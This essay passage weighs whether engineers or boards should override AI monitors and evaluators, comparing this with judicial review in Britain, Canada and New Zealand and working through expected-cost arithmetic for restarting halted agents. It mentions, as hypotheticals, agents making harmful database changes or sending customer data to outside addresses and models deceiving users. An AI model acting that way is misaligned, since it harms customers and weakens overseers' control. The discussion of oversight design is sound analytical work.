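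Poor information makes the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and traced 105 of them partly to how users reviewed actions. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. An engineer who approves a restart faces a similar problem, because the engineer has read the command that adds an empty column but not the commands the agent will issue next.

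Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, could lead the engineer to make a bad restart, because the agent is an automated system just as the monitor is, and the agent's proposal is the one that lets her finish the job. People also tend to take the easier course. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when correction took extra effort. If restarting takes one keystroke and investigating takes twenty minutes, restarting is easier. A company can reverse this by making the restart the slower option.

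The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. An engineer protecting a live database may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers or Yan's volunteers. None of these studies measured how often engineers are right when they restart a halted agent, and none involved a company board.

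### When overrides are worth their cost

Overrides can do more harm than good even when most of them are correct. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The monitor stops 18 of the harmful actions and 49 harmless ones. An engineer reviews all 67 stopped actions and judges 80% of each kind correctly, so on average she releases about 39 harmless actions and 3.6 harmful ones.

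If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a harmful action does *H* units, her overrides prevent 39.2 units and cause 3.6*H*. They do more good than harm only if *H* is below 39.2/3.6, or about 11. A harmful change to a live customer database would usually do far more harm than eleven needless stops, so in the agent case this engineer should not override the halts, even though more than nine in ten of her restarts would be harmless.

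The result depends on how well the reviewer separates harmful actions from harmless ones. The second row of the table uses approval rates from Yan's experiment, in which 44 users approved 46% of the excessive actions and about 89% of the necessary ones. The 89% is estimated from how many required actions they completed. The figures in the last row are invented.

| Reviewer | Harmless actions freed (of 49) | Harmful actions released (of 18) | Overrides pay if a harm costs less than |
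|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 80% of halts correctly | 39.2 | 3.6 | 11 needless stops |
| Approves at the rates in Yan's experiment | 43.4 | 8.3 | 5 needless stops |
| Restarts 97% without reading | 47.5 | 17.5 | 2.7 needless stops |
| Restarts only on narrow grounds (30% of harmless halts, 1% of harmful ones) | 14.7 | 0.2 | 82 needless stops |

A reviewer who restarts agents without reading the log has a limit of 2.7, whatever share she restarts, because that is the ratio of needless halts to justified ones. If a harm were less bad than 2.7 needless halts, the company would do better to turn the halts off. Allowing overrides only on narrow grounds frees fewer harmless actions, but it remains worthwhile when harms are much worse than that. If a harm is as bad as 20 needless halts, the narrow rule saves the equivalent of about 11 needless halts, while the engineer who judges 80% correctly adds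 the equivalent of about 33.

Overrides look better when harmful actions are rarer. With 10 harmful actions in 1,000 and the same error rates, the first engineer's limit doubles to about 22. The time she spends reviewing lowers her limit. If each review is a tenth as bad as a needless stop, her limit in the original example falls from 11 to 9.

Companies can also limit the damage from a harmful restart. If the engineer first runs the command on a copy of the database, or can undo it within a minute, a mistake might do as much harm as three needless stops instead of a hundred. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends such recovery measures so that users don't have to catch every problem before they approve. These measures don't help if the agent has already sent customers' data to an outside address.

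The same method gives a stricter answer for the release case if evaluators' objections are justified more often. Suppose half of an evaluator's objections are justified and the board judges 80% of them correctly. Its overrides then do more good than harm only if releasing a harmful model is less than four times as bad as needlessly holding back a safe one. A board that expects a serious accident to be ten times as bad as a delayed launch should not override on its own judgement, even with 80% accuracy, and would need one of the narrower grounds.

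### Responsibility, skill and correction

Poor average results aren't enough reason for a company to abolish overrides. In the bail study, one judge in ten did better than the tool, and a company that banned all overrides would lose the judgement of engineers who could do the same. It could find those engineers with a randomised trial of halts on a copy of the database. Those who consistently did better than the monitor could keep a wide power to restart, and the rest could have a narrow one.

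Overrides can also expose a monitor's mistakes. If engineers repeatedly restart agents after one kind of halt and nothing goes wrong, the monitor probably needs adjusting. But engineers can provide much of this information by objecting to a halt, even if they cannot override it, and they can get the rest by testing the halted action on a copy of the database. Boards cannot test the release of a model without exposing the public to it. The nearest equivalent is a limited release to a few customers, which would itself require the evaluator's agreement or an override.

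Maintaining skill is a stronger reason for keeping people involved, because an engineer who never judges a halt will be unprepared when the monitor fails. But she can practise without deciding real cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests regular exercises in which people do the underlying task without AI. A company could also insert occasional test halts with known answers, much as airports show baggage screeners false images of weapons, and use the results to spot fatigue.

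The argument from responsibility is that somebody must answer for what happens, and that a person can answer only if she had the power to decide otherwise. Sterz and colleagues think this power is not enough. On their account, a person who oversees an AI system is morally responsible only if she can affect the outcome, knows enough about the situation and controls her own actions. To be effective, she must also have suitable intentions. An engineer with a restart button has the power, but if she has thirty seconds, a one-line notice and two hundred halts to clear before the end of her shift, she may lack the knowledge, and exhaustion may weaken her self-control.

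A company can give an engineer an override button without enough time or information to use it well, and still blame her when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, while the company that designed her job escapes it. This is a serious objection to overrides that exist mainly on paper, but it doesn't apply when an engineer has enough time and information to judge a few halts a day.

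The risk of blame may also distort decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without recommendations to the judge, and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, probably because a judge who followed it can point to it if the defendant commits a crime. By the same logic, a director who overrides an evaluator to release a model takes the blame alone if the release goes badly, while one who follows the evaluator can cite the report if the delay proves needless. That might make some directors too cautious, although their interest in launching pushes them the other way.

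A person can be responsible for what an agent does without reviewing each halt. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that continuous review of single actions defeats the purpose of using an agent. They want people to exercise more of their control beforehand, by setting the agent's limits and deciding when it must hand a decision to a person, and to revise these rules after seeing what happened. Whoever sets the limits then owes an explanation for the results, even if they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

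On this view, making halts binding leaves no gap in responsibility, because the company's managers picked the monitor, decided which halts engineers could override and set how much time the engineers would have. If a needless halt costs a customer money, or a rushed restart destroys the orders table, those managers have to explain why they chose those rules.

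## Strong and weak review in constitutional theory

People may object that a decision was theirs to make, even when whoever took it from them has better judgment. Constitutional lawyers have argued about this objection for decades, because courts in many countries can strike down laws passed by elected legislatures. The American scholar Alexander Bickel called the problem the "counter-majoritarian difficulty", since unelected judges override the people's representatives.

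In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the best-known modern argument against giving courts this power. He sets aside the merits of particular rulings because people's support for judicial review tends to depend on whether they like its results.

### Two kinds of review

Under *strong review*, a court can refuse to apply a law to a case it plainly covers, or change the law's effect to protect someone's rights. Other courts follow the ruling, so the law no longer has any effect even if it stays on the statute book. Some European courts can go further and strike the law out altogether. Under *weak review*, a court can examine a law and declare that it violates rights, but must still apply it.

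Waldron objects only to strong review of laws passed by an elected legislature. He assumes that courts may check the actions of ministers and officials, who must stay within the law even if voters elected them. He also respects one argument for weak review. Legislators can't always foresee which rights a law will affect, so it is useful to let people raise a problem once it appears. Under weak review, a court can draw attention to the problem and leave the legislature to decide what to do.

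### Waldron's argument

The argument applies to a society that meets four conditions. Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, and all adults can vote for the legislature. Its courts also work well, with independent and mostly unelected judges. Most citizens and officials take individual and minority rights seriously. But they disagree persistently and in good faith about what those rights are.

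People who care equally about free speech can disagree about whether the law should ban racist hate speech. A bill of rights rarely settles the dispute, because its wording is broad enough for both sides to claim its support. A rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights doesn't settle it either, because people disagree about whether the decision violates rights. They therefore need a procedure whose results the losing side can accept.

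Waldron distinguishes two kinds of reason for choosing a procedure. *Outcome-related* reasons favour whichever procedure is most likely to reach the right answer. *Process-related* reasons concern who is entitled to take part. A stranger on a bus might judge better than a parent whether a child deserves punishment, but the decision still belongs to the parent. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People who take rights seriously disagree about them in good faith, and society has to settle many of these disagreements.
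2. Outcome-related reasons do not clearly favour courts over legislatures.
3. Process-related reasons strongly favour legislatures.
4. Legislatures should therefore have the final say.

Defenders of courts say that judges see how a law affects real individuals. Waldron replies that little about the individual remains in a case by the time it reaches the highest court, and that campaign groups often choose plaintiffs to suit their argument. Defenders also say that judges give careful reasons. Waldron replies that judges worry about whether they are entitled to decide, so they write mostly about precedents and the wording of old texts. In *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 American abortion case, the Supreme Court's opinion ran to about fifty pages, but only a couple of paragraphs dealt with the moral importance of reproductive rights. When the House of Commons debated abortion in 1966, discussion of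 the status of the fetus, the predicament of pregnant women and other central questions filled about a hundred pages of the official record, and even opponents of the bill praised the debate.

This example shows that a legislature can reason well about rights, but not that legislatures usually do. The parties had suspended their normal discipline for the debate, and Waldron chose it because it was a good one. He admits that legislative debate can be disgraceful, but he treats bad debates as departures from what legislatures are for, whereas he thinks legalism is how courts are meant to work. That may be fair as a comparison of ideals, but someone choosing between two real institutions needs to know how often each falls short.

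Raz thought that only outcome-related reasons should decide who enforces rights, though he accepted that these could favor either legislatures or courts. Legislators may follow sectional interests, but judges may fail to understand the people affected by a decision that doesn't affect them. Waldron replies that a country has some reason to settle its own disputes even if a foreign government would settle them better. Hershovitz similarly objects that people want a say for its own sake.

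For the third premise, Waldron imagines a citizen on the losing side of a decision who asks why these people should decide, and why they gave no more weight to those who agreed with her. If a legislature decided, there are good answers to both questions. She had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members, and majority voting counts each opinion equally. If nine judges decided, the answers are much weaker. Elected politicians appointed the judges, but voters cannot remove them. The judges also decide by majority vote, but they represent nobody, so Waldron sees no reason of fairness to count their votes equally.

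A defender of courts could say that judges vote because voting makes them more accurate. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are right more often than not, and decide independently, a majority is more reliable than the average voter. Nine judges who are each right 60% of the time would reach the right decision about 73% of the time, but 501 legislators who are each right only 55% of the time would reach it almost 99% of the time. Real legislators vote with their parties rather than independently, which removes most of this advantage, and if each were right less than half the time, adding members would make the legislature less reliable. The theorem therefore doesn't clearly favor either institution.

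### When the assumptions fail

People usually worry that majority rule will let a majority oppress a minority. Waldron distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake. Losing a vote is not oppression by itself, but the danger arises when the same people are in both groups, as when white legislators vote for white privileges over the opposition of black legislators. On abortion, by contrast, women and men are on both sides.

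Waldron expects this overlap to be rare where most people care about one another's rights. Where it is common, his third condition fails, and he accepts that the argument may fail too. Courts may then be needed to protect people from prejudice about race, sex or religion. He suggests that US legislatures may have peculiar faults. But courts aren't necessarily better where legislatures are bad. The Supreme Court allowed the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and in 1842 it struck down a state law meant to protect black people from slave-catchers.

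It is also hard to decide whether a society meets the conditions. A minority may say that the majority does not take its rights seriously, while the majority says that it does and that the two sides only disagree about what those rights are. If the legislature settles the question, the majority is judging itself, whereas a court that settled it would be deciding how much power it has. Waldron is right that somebody must always have the last word, but that does not give the minority a reason to trust the majority.

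### Fallon on unequal errors

The constitutional lawyer Richard Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, accepts for the sake of argument that judges are no better than legislators at identifying rights. He still defends judicial review because he thinks failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting it too much. He compares this with American federal criminal trials, where all twelve jurors must agree to convict. A simple majority would make fewer mistakes overall, but convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

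Suppose a legislature passes 100 disputed laws, 20 of which violate rights, and a court judges 70% of each kind correctly. The court strikes down 14 of the 20 bad laws but also 24 of the 80 good ones. Mistakes rise from 20 without review to 30 with it, because 6 bad laws stay in force and 24 good ones are lost. Review still improves matters if leaving a bad law in force is more than about 1.7 times (24 divided by 14) as bad as losing a good one.

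The judges need some ability to tell the two kinds of law apart. If they struck down laws at random, review would be worthwhile only if a violation were more than four times as bad as the loss of a good law. In that case, the country would do better to have none of the disputed laws. Fallon therefore assumes that courts notice some serious risks that legislatures miss. He also assumes that passing laws endangers rights more than failing to pass them, that some rights matter more than others, and that a well-designed system can limit the harm from overprotection. He believes most Western democracies meet these conditions, but doesn't try to prove it.

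The argument is weaker when there are rights on both sides. Between 1880 and 1935, American courts struck down about 170 laws on labour conditions and relations, often in the name of freedom of contract. If workers had a right to the protection those laws gave them, the courts were violating rights and not merely overprotecting them. Fallon accepts this point and would give courts a smaller role when two fundamental rights conflict, and none when a legislature is conscientiously protecting one right without plausibly threatening another.

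This is a large concession, because many of the disputes that concern Waldron, such as abortion and affirmative action, involve claims of right on both sides. Fallon's argument works best when an individual faces the power of the state, as a criminal suspect does. Even then, it supports an extra veto but doesn't show that judges should hold it. A second elected chamber could also block bad laws, and voters could remove its members. Judges can see what a law has done since it passed, but Fallon grants that this advantage largely disappears if the legislature can respond to a ruling, so it supports weak review about as well as strong review.

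On process, Fallon argues that democracy is only one source of legitimacy, and that people also have reason to respect decisions from institutions that protect rights well, even when they disagree with the result. This answers Waldron only if judicial review does protect rights better overall, so the legitimacy argument depends on the argument about errors.

The Canadian legal theorist Allan Hutchinson (2009) takes a more strongly democratic position than either of them. He doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for identifying the correct answer to a dispute about rights, and argues that without such grounds, arguments about outcomes rest on arguments about process. That doubt is a serious problem for Fallon, who must know roughly which laws violate rights before he can compare the harms of the two errors. But complete doubt would also prevent people from confidently criticising a legislature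 that allowed slavery, and it would weaken the case for democracy, since political equality is itself a claim about rights. Waldron's position is more moderate, because he thinks there may be a truth about rights even though reasonable people disagree about it.

### Arguments that review can serve democracy

Ronald Dworkin argued that strong review does not necessarily make a country less democratic. In his view, majority voting has no authority among people who do not treat one another with equal concern and respect. If terrorists let a hostage vote on his own fate, he would have no reason to accept the result. A court therefore makes the community more democratic when it strikes down a law that violates the conditions of fair voting. If the court is mistaken, it harms democracy, but no more than a legislature that makes the same mistake.

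Waldron replies that a procedure can be unfair even when it is used to decide a question about democracy. If only men could vote on who should have the vote, women could object to the procedure whatever its result. He also thinks Dworkin asks too much if he holds that majority decisions are legitimate only among people with correct views of each other's rights, since no society meets that standard. Waldron thinks it should be enough that people try in good faith to work out what those rights are.

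These replies succeed against Dworkin's general claim, which he offered as an answer to the democratic objection, not as a positive case for courts. But his argument is harder to dismiss when a law stops voters from removing the people who passed it. A party that draws electoral districts to keep itself in power can't cite its own election as proof of a fair procedure. Waldron calls American districting disgraceful but adds that the courts have hardly dared to interfere.

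The legal scholar Tom Hickey defends judicial review on grounds of legitimacy instead of better outcomes. One argument of this kind starts from the republican idea that people are unfree when others hold power over them that they cannot challenge. Someone in a permanent minority can vote in every election without ever affecting a law, but a court must hear her case and give reasons even if nobody else agrees with her. Waldron responds to arguments about access that people often turn to courts to get more influence than their votes would give them. That complaint is fair when made about a well-funded campaign group, but less so about a prisoner or an asylum seeker who cannot vote. Still, a court can hear a case and give reasons without having the final say, so weak review can provide both, though it can't guarantee that anything will change for the person.

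One can also accept many of Waldron's premises without giving the legislature the last word. Some theorists would send disputes about rights to a *minipublic*, a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence and arguments before deciding. This gives the losing citizen a better answer than a court can, because she had the same chance as anyone else of taking part. The members don't need to win elections, and they can discuss the moral question without worrying about precedents.

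Small panels can misrepresent the public, however. If people divide 55% to 45% on a question, a random panel of 99 will have a majority for the less popular side about 16% of the time. With 501 members, the chance falls to about 1%. Discussion is also meant to let members change their minds, but the result then depends on what they heard, and therefore on who chose the experts. Ireland avoided some of these problems by keeping its Citizens' Assembly advisory. Its 99 members recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, and voters approved the change in a referendum the following year.

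### Britain's declarations of incompatibility

Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 is the standard example of weak review. Judges must interpret a law, as far as possible, so that it respects the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. If they cannot, the higher courts may issue a *declaration of incompatibility*. The law stays in force, and the person who brought the case may get nothing from the declaration. Ministers can change the law through a fast-track procedure called a remedial order, but neither they nor Parliament has a legal duty to act.

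The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) lists 63 declarations between October 2000 and July 2025:

| What happened by 31 July 2025 | Declarations |
|---|---|
| A higher court overturned it | 13 |
| Parliament had already changed the law | 5 |
| Ministers changed the law by remedial order | 11 |
| Other legislation dealt with it | 16 |
| Various other measures dealt with it | 1 |
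| Still open to appeal | 4 |
| Government had proposed a remedial order | 6 |
| Government was considering its response | 7 |

Leaving out the first two groups and those still open to appeal, 41 declarations called for a response, and the authorities had dealt with 28 of them (68%). Of the other 13, eleven were made in 2024 or later, one in 2023 and one in 2021, so the authorities had dealt with 28 of the 30 made before 2024.

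The count depends partly on how courts divide up their rulings. Eight of the 13 unresolved declarations came from litigation over a single law, which offered some people immunity from prosecution for crimes during the conflict in Northern Ireland. The table also shows that higher courts overturned about a fifth of all declarations. Under weak review, a declaration leaves the law in force, so these mistakes did less damage than they would have under strong review.

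Compliance with a declaration has other causes besides respect for British judges, so reform that follows a declaration is not proof that the declaration caused it. Someone who wins a declaration but sees no change can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments do bind Britain under international law. A new government may also have wanted the change anyway. After taking office in July 2024, ministers dropped their predecessors' appeal against the declarations on the Northern Ireland immunity law.

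### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Canadian courts can refuse to apply laws that violate the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. But under section 33, the "notwithstanding clause", Parliament or a provincial legislature can declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. These include freedom of religion, freedom of expression, equality and the rights of criminal suspects. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it.

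In 2006 Waldron counted Canada as a case of strong review because its legislatures rarely used the notwithstanding clause. Jeffrey Goldsworthy had argued in 2003 that a rarely used override can still satisfy democracy, since voters are entitled to leave it unused. Waldron answered that the real problem is that the clause requires legislators to present themselves as setting rights aside, when they usually believe that they are respecting rights and that the judges have misunderstood those rights.

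The clause has since become more prominent. In 2019 Quebec passed Bill 21, which bans certain public-sector workers from wearing religious symbols, and invoked section 33 before any court had ruled on the law. The province has renewed the declaration once. The Supreme Court of Canada issued *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) on 27 November, and six of the seven judges held that Quebec had used its override powers validly. According to CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026), Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature need not wait for a court ruling or show that it has an important objective.

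The court did find one violation. All seven judges agreed that Bill 21's ban on face coverings in Quebec's legislature infringed democratic rights when applied to elected members. Section 33 does not cover those rights, so the Charter lets legislatures override many court rulings, but not those that protect the elections that give them their authority. This limit comes close to the part of Dworkin's argument that is hardest to answer.

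The judges divided more closely, four to three, in favour of letting courts declare that a law violates the Charter even when section 33 keeps it in force. But the court issued no such declaration, and Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the four judges' view counts as a binding ruling. Three of them would have struck down the law on other grounds, so only Justice Nicholas Kasirer directly faced the question. The court will return to it in March 2027, in an appeal from Saskatchewan. One of the four has since left the court, and three of the nine judges who will hear the appeal have not yet given their views.

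If courts can make these declarations, Canada will have something like the British system for every law that invokes the clause. Lawyers interviewed by Mach (2026), in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, expect more challenges to such laws. A legislature that invokes section 33 at the outset decides before it has heard how the law affects particular people, and the declarations would supply that information. Waldron's argument for weak review, that rights problems often appear only later, supports letting a court describe them even though it cannot stop the law.

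Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, argues that Quebec implicitly acknowledged that Bill 21 was unconstitutional by immediately invoking the notwithstanding clause to protect it. That may be so, but a government could also invoke the clause because it expects to lose in court and thinks the judges would be wrong. A judicial declaration would at least make public which rights the judges thought the law violated, and voters could compare the judges' view with the government's.

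### Whether weak review stays weak

Courts' formal powers, like those in other organisations, are a poor guide to who prevails. British courts can't stop a law, but the laws they rule against usually get changed. Canadian courts can stop most laws, but not one like Bill 21. The outcome depends partly on who has to act after a ruling and how openly they have to do it.

| System | Effect of an adverse ruling | What keeps the law in force |
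|---|---|---|
| United States | Courts stop applying the law | A constitutional amendment or a later change of mind by the court |
| Canada, ordinary law | Courts stop applying the law | For many rights, a new law that invokes section 33, with renewal every five years |
| Canada, law that already invokes section 33 | The law continues, perhaps with a declaration against it | Renewal every five years |
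| Britain | The law continues, with a declaration against it | No action needed |
| New Zealand | The law continues, with a declaration against it | No action needed, but the government must respond publicly |

New Zealand has moved towards stronger review. When Waldron wrote, its courts had suggested that they might declare laws inconsistent with the country's bill of rights, but such declarations had no legal effect on the legislative process. The Supreme Court confirmed the power to make them in 2018, and a 2022 law requires the government to present Parliament with a response to each declaration within six months. Parliament can still keep the law that the court declared inconsistent.

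Judges can also strengthen weak review through interpretation. In *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), a housing law protected people who had lived with a tenant "as his or her wife or husband". Britain's highest court read this to include same-sex partners, which gave the surviving partner the protection at once. Waldron's definition of strong review includes changing a law's effect in ways its text does not envisage, so a bold enough interpretation counts as strong review. Parliament could still have reversed the result with a clearer law. Since such cases produce no declaration, the count of 63 understates the courts' influence. Policy Exchange's *The Impact of the Human Rights Act 1998* examines this wider influence, including the new techniques that the act brought into British law, through 25 cases from 2000 to 2024. But these cases were chosen to illustrate a trend, so they cannot show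 how common it is.

Canada has moved the other way. Goldsworthy thought that a legislature using section 33 would face the "politically lethal" charge of subverting constitutional rights. Quebec has used the clause anyway, and Saskatchewan used it in 2023 for a law on pupils who want to change their names or pronouns at school. But using it still carries political risk. Ontario invoked the clause in 2022 to impose a contract on school support workers and ban them from striking, then repealed the law within two weeks after protests and threats of a wider strike. Governments seem able to use the clause with little political damage when most voters support the law or pay little attention to the people it affects, which is also when a minority most needs protection.

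Declarations that a government wants to resist are the best test of whether weak review has become strong. The Strasbourg court had already ruled against Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners when a Scottish court declared it incompatible with the Convention in 2007. The House of Commons still voted 234 to 22 in 2011 to keep the ban. The government later made limited changes, such as letting prisoners vote while on temporary release. The Ministry of Justice counts the declaration as fully addressed, though most convicted prisoners still cannot vote.

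## Monitors that nobody elected

Waldron defends decisions by elected legislatures. An AI monitor usually overrules someone other than a legislature, so how far his argument applies depends on whose decision the monitor overrules. The table applies his four conditions to three decision-makers, with the monitor in place of the court.

| Waldron's condition | Company board | Regulator | Legislature |
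|---|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker is democratic | No. Shareholders elect it. | Partly. Elected politicians set its task and can change it. | Yes, in a working democracy. |
| The reviewer works well and is independent | Doubtful if the company can end the evaluator's access. | Doubtful if the regulator also licenses the evaluator. | Possible if a law protects the evaluator. |
| The decision-maker takes other people's rights and safety seriously | Sometimes, but launching pays. | Usually, because the law requires it. | Usually. |
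| The two sides disagree in good faith | Hard to tell, because the board gains from one answer. | Usually. | Usually. |

### Overruling a company, a regulator or a legislature

Suppose a company releases a model against its evaluator's advice, and the model deceives a pensioner about her savings. She could ask Waldron's question of why these people got to decide. The directors can answer that shareholders elected them, but she owns no shares. The evaluator has no better answer, since she did not elect it either. Letting the evaluator make the final decision would take no vote away from her, so Waldron's process argument does not apply directly.

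The board's own right to decide is also open to question. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that people who use technology to exercise power over others need justified aims, proper procedures and the authority to hold that power. During the Covid pandemic, Google and Apple designed the system that let phones warn people about contact with an infected person. They chose a version that protected privacy but could not help health officials trace contacts by hand. Lazar objects that this choice belonged to public health authorities, and leaves open whether the companies weighed privacy and health correctly.

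The same complaint can be made against a board that decides how much deception the public must put up with and against an evaluator that makes that decision instead. Even if the board lacks authority over the public, it does not follow that whoever disagrees with the board has that authority.

A regulator acts on authority that elected politicians delegated to it, so overruling it can displace their choice. Often, though, the regulator only permits a release, and a company that has promised to follow its evaluator can hold the model back without defying anyone, just as a shop may refuse to stock food that inspectors have passed. The two conflict when the regulator requires something the evaluator has ruled unsafe, such as releasing a tool for finding software flaws because criminals already have one like it. If the evaluator's power comes only from a contract with the company, the regulator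 should prevail. If the legislature gave both of them a say, the evaluator can refuse without usurping the regulator's authority, because the legislature divided that authority between them.

In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, as Caputo (2026) recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Caputo thinks such rulings make it clearer who is responsible for a decision but leave the government less capable of making good ones. A regulator who answers to the president has a stronger democratic claim against an unelected evaluator. But a president who wants a model released can now dismiss a regulator who objects, which makes an independent second opinion more useful.

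Waldron's objection applies in full when a monitor overrules a legislature. Suppose a law lets companies release models that deceive users in up to 2% of conversations, and an evaluator with a legal veto blocks a model at 1.5% because it thinks the limit should be 1%. Voters disagreed about the limit in good faith and their representatives settled it, whereas the evaluator represents nobody. If the evaluator instead blocks a model at 3%, it is applying the legislature's decision, and the objection doesn't apply. The objection also applies in full when a monitor overrules an elected government acting within the law, since voters can remove its ministers.

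A company could still agree by contract to a limit of 1%, because a law that permits a product does not oblige anyone to sell it. But if every leading developer signed the same contract with the same evaluator, the public would live under a rule that its representatives had considered and rejected. Lazar treats power as more worrying when it is concentrated, and these contracts would together have the effect of a private law, even though each is harmless alone.

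One reply to Waldron is that legislatures neglect some people. The legal scholar John Hart Ely argued that courts should step in when those in power shut their opponents out of politics, or when a majority disadvantages a minority out of prejudice. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, extends this argument to AI systems, which can harm groups that are missing from their training data. A monitor might claim a similar role on behalf of foreigners, who may be harmed by a model but cannot vote in the country where it is made. Present evaluators are poorly placed to make that claim because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the specialist outside organisations are all in the United States and the United Kingdom.

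### Unequal errors

Fallon defended an extra veto by arguing that failing to protect people is usually worse than protecting them too much. That argument doesn't depend on any premise about elections, so it applies to all three decision-makers, but it weakens as the decision-maker's own checks improve.

Suppose companies build 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and a monitor stops 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. If the companies would otherwise release everything, the monitor stops 16 dangerous models and 8 safe ones. It does more good than harm as long as releasing a dangerous model is more than half as bad as stopping a safe one.

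Now suppose an equally accurate regulator has already screened the models and approved 4 dangerous ones and 72 safe ones. If the monitor's errors are independent of the regulator's, it stops another 3.2 dangerous models and 7.2 safe ones on average, so approving a dangerous model must be at least 2.25 times as bad as blocking a safe one to justify the second veto. If the two rely on the same tests and the monitor catches only one of the remaining four dangerous models, that threshold rises to about seven times. Catastrophic risks could still meet it, but many ordinary ones would not.

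When used against a legislature, the argument also weakens if there are rights on both sides, a limit Fallon himself accepted. A legislature might approve a model that diagnoses rare diseases, despite some dangerous mistakes, because patients are dying without a diagnosis. Blocking the model would then also lead to deaths, which an evaluator that looks only for danger would not count.

### Where monitors differ from courts

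Courts rule mainly on rights, while monitors rule mainly on risk. Waldron thought that arguments about outcomes favoured neither courts nor legislatures, partly because people have no agreed way to check who is right about rights. Predictions of risk are sometimes easier to check, because a model either deceives its users or does not. An evaluator can therefore gather evidence that it judges better than the people it overrules, which a constitutional court can hardly do. Such evidence can show that the evaluator is better at predicting how often a model will deceive people, but not that it is better at deciding what rate of deception is acceptable.

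Judges also publish reasons. Waldron complained that those reasons dwell on precedent and old texts, but a monitor may give none at all. An evaluator's contract can keep its report secret, and a simple automated filter has no reasons to report. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that when public bodies automate decisions, accuracy is necessary but not enough, because legitimacy also depends on reasons, participation and review. By that standard, a monitor could be more accurate than any court and still have a weaker claim to obedience from the people it rules against.

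Finally, litigants do not choose their judge or pay the judge's salary. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares company-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring companies to pay into a common fund, from which a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. Until something like that exists, an evaluator paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. Its objections are therefore more credible than its approvals, because it risks losing the company's business when it objects.

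### Findings of fact and acceptable risk

*The advantages of the new separation of powers* (Vibert, 2009) describes modern government as divided between unelected bodies, which gather evidence, and elected ones, which make value judgements. If he is right, a monitor needs no democratic standing to determine whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but it does need it to decide whether the danger is small enough to accept.

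Kalkar and colleagues draw a strict conclusion from a similar division. They argue that an evaluator's findings should be "evidence, not verdicts", and that regulators, courts, insurers and buyers should decide what follows from them. They worry, among other things, that evaluators tend to share the companies' ideas about which risks matter. They want binding rulings only when a company refuses to give an evaluator information, in which case an arbitration authority would make the final decision.

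Separating facts from values can also support binding verdicts. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that society settle the acceptable failure rate for each use of AI through public deliberation, before anyone tests a system. The test then has a definite result. With a police breath test, the legislature sets the alcohol limit and the officer only measures. An evaluator could likewise issue a binding "stop" without deciding how much risk the public should bear.

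The first obstacle is that hardly anyone has set such limits for advanced AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define them as an unsolved problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer zero on consulting the public or regulators about the risks they would accept. Public procedures are also slow. Caputo notes that American regulators took three years to change one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles and had to process 700,000 comments. Leading AI developers release a new model about every two months, so a legislature would have to set limits for whole classes of models instead of ruling on each one.

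Measurement also involves value judgements. Suppose the law allows deception in at most 2% of conversations, and an evaluator finds it in 15 of 1,000 test conversations. The measured rate is 1.5%, but a model whose true rate was exactly 2% would produce 15 or fewer cases about 15% of the time. The model therefore fails if the company has to show with 95% confidence that the model is within the limit, but passes if the evaluator has to show with the same confidence that it exceeds the limit. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether approving a model that exceeds the limit is worse than stopping one that complies. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be.

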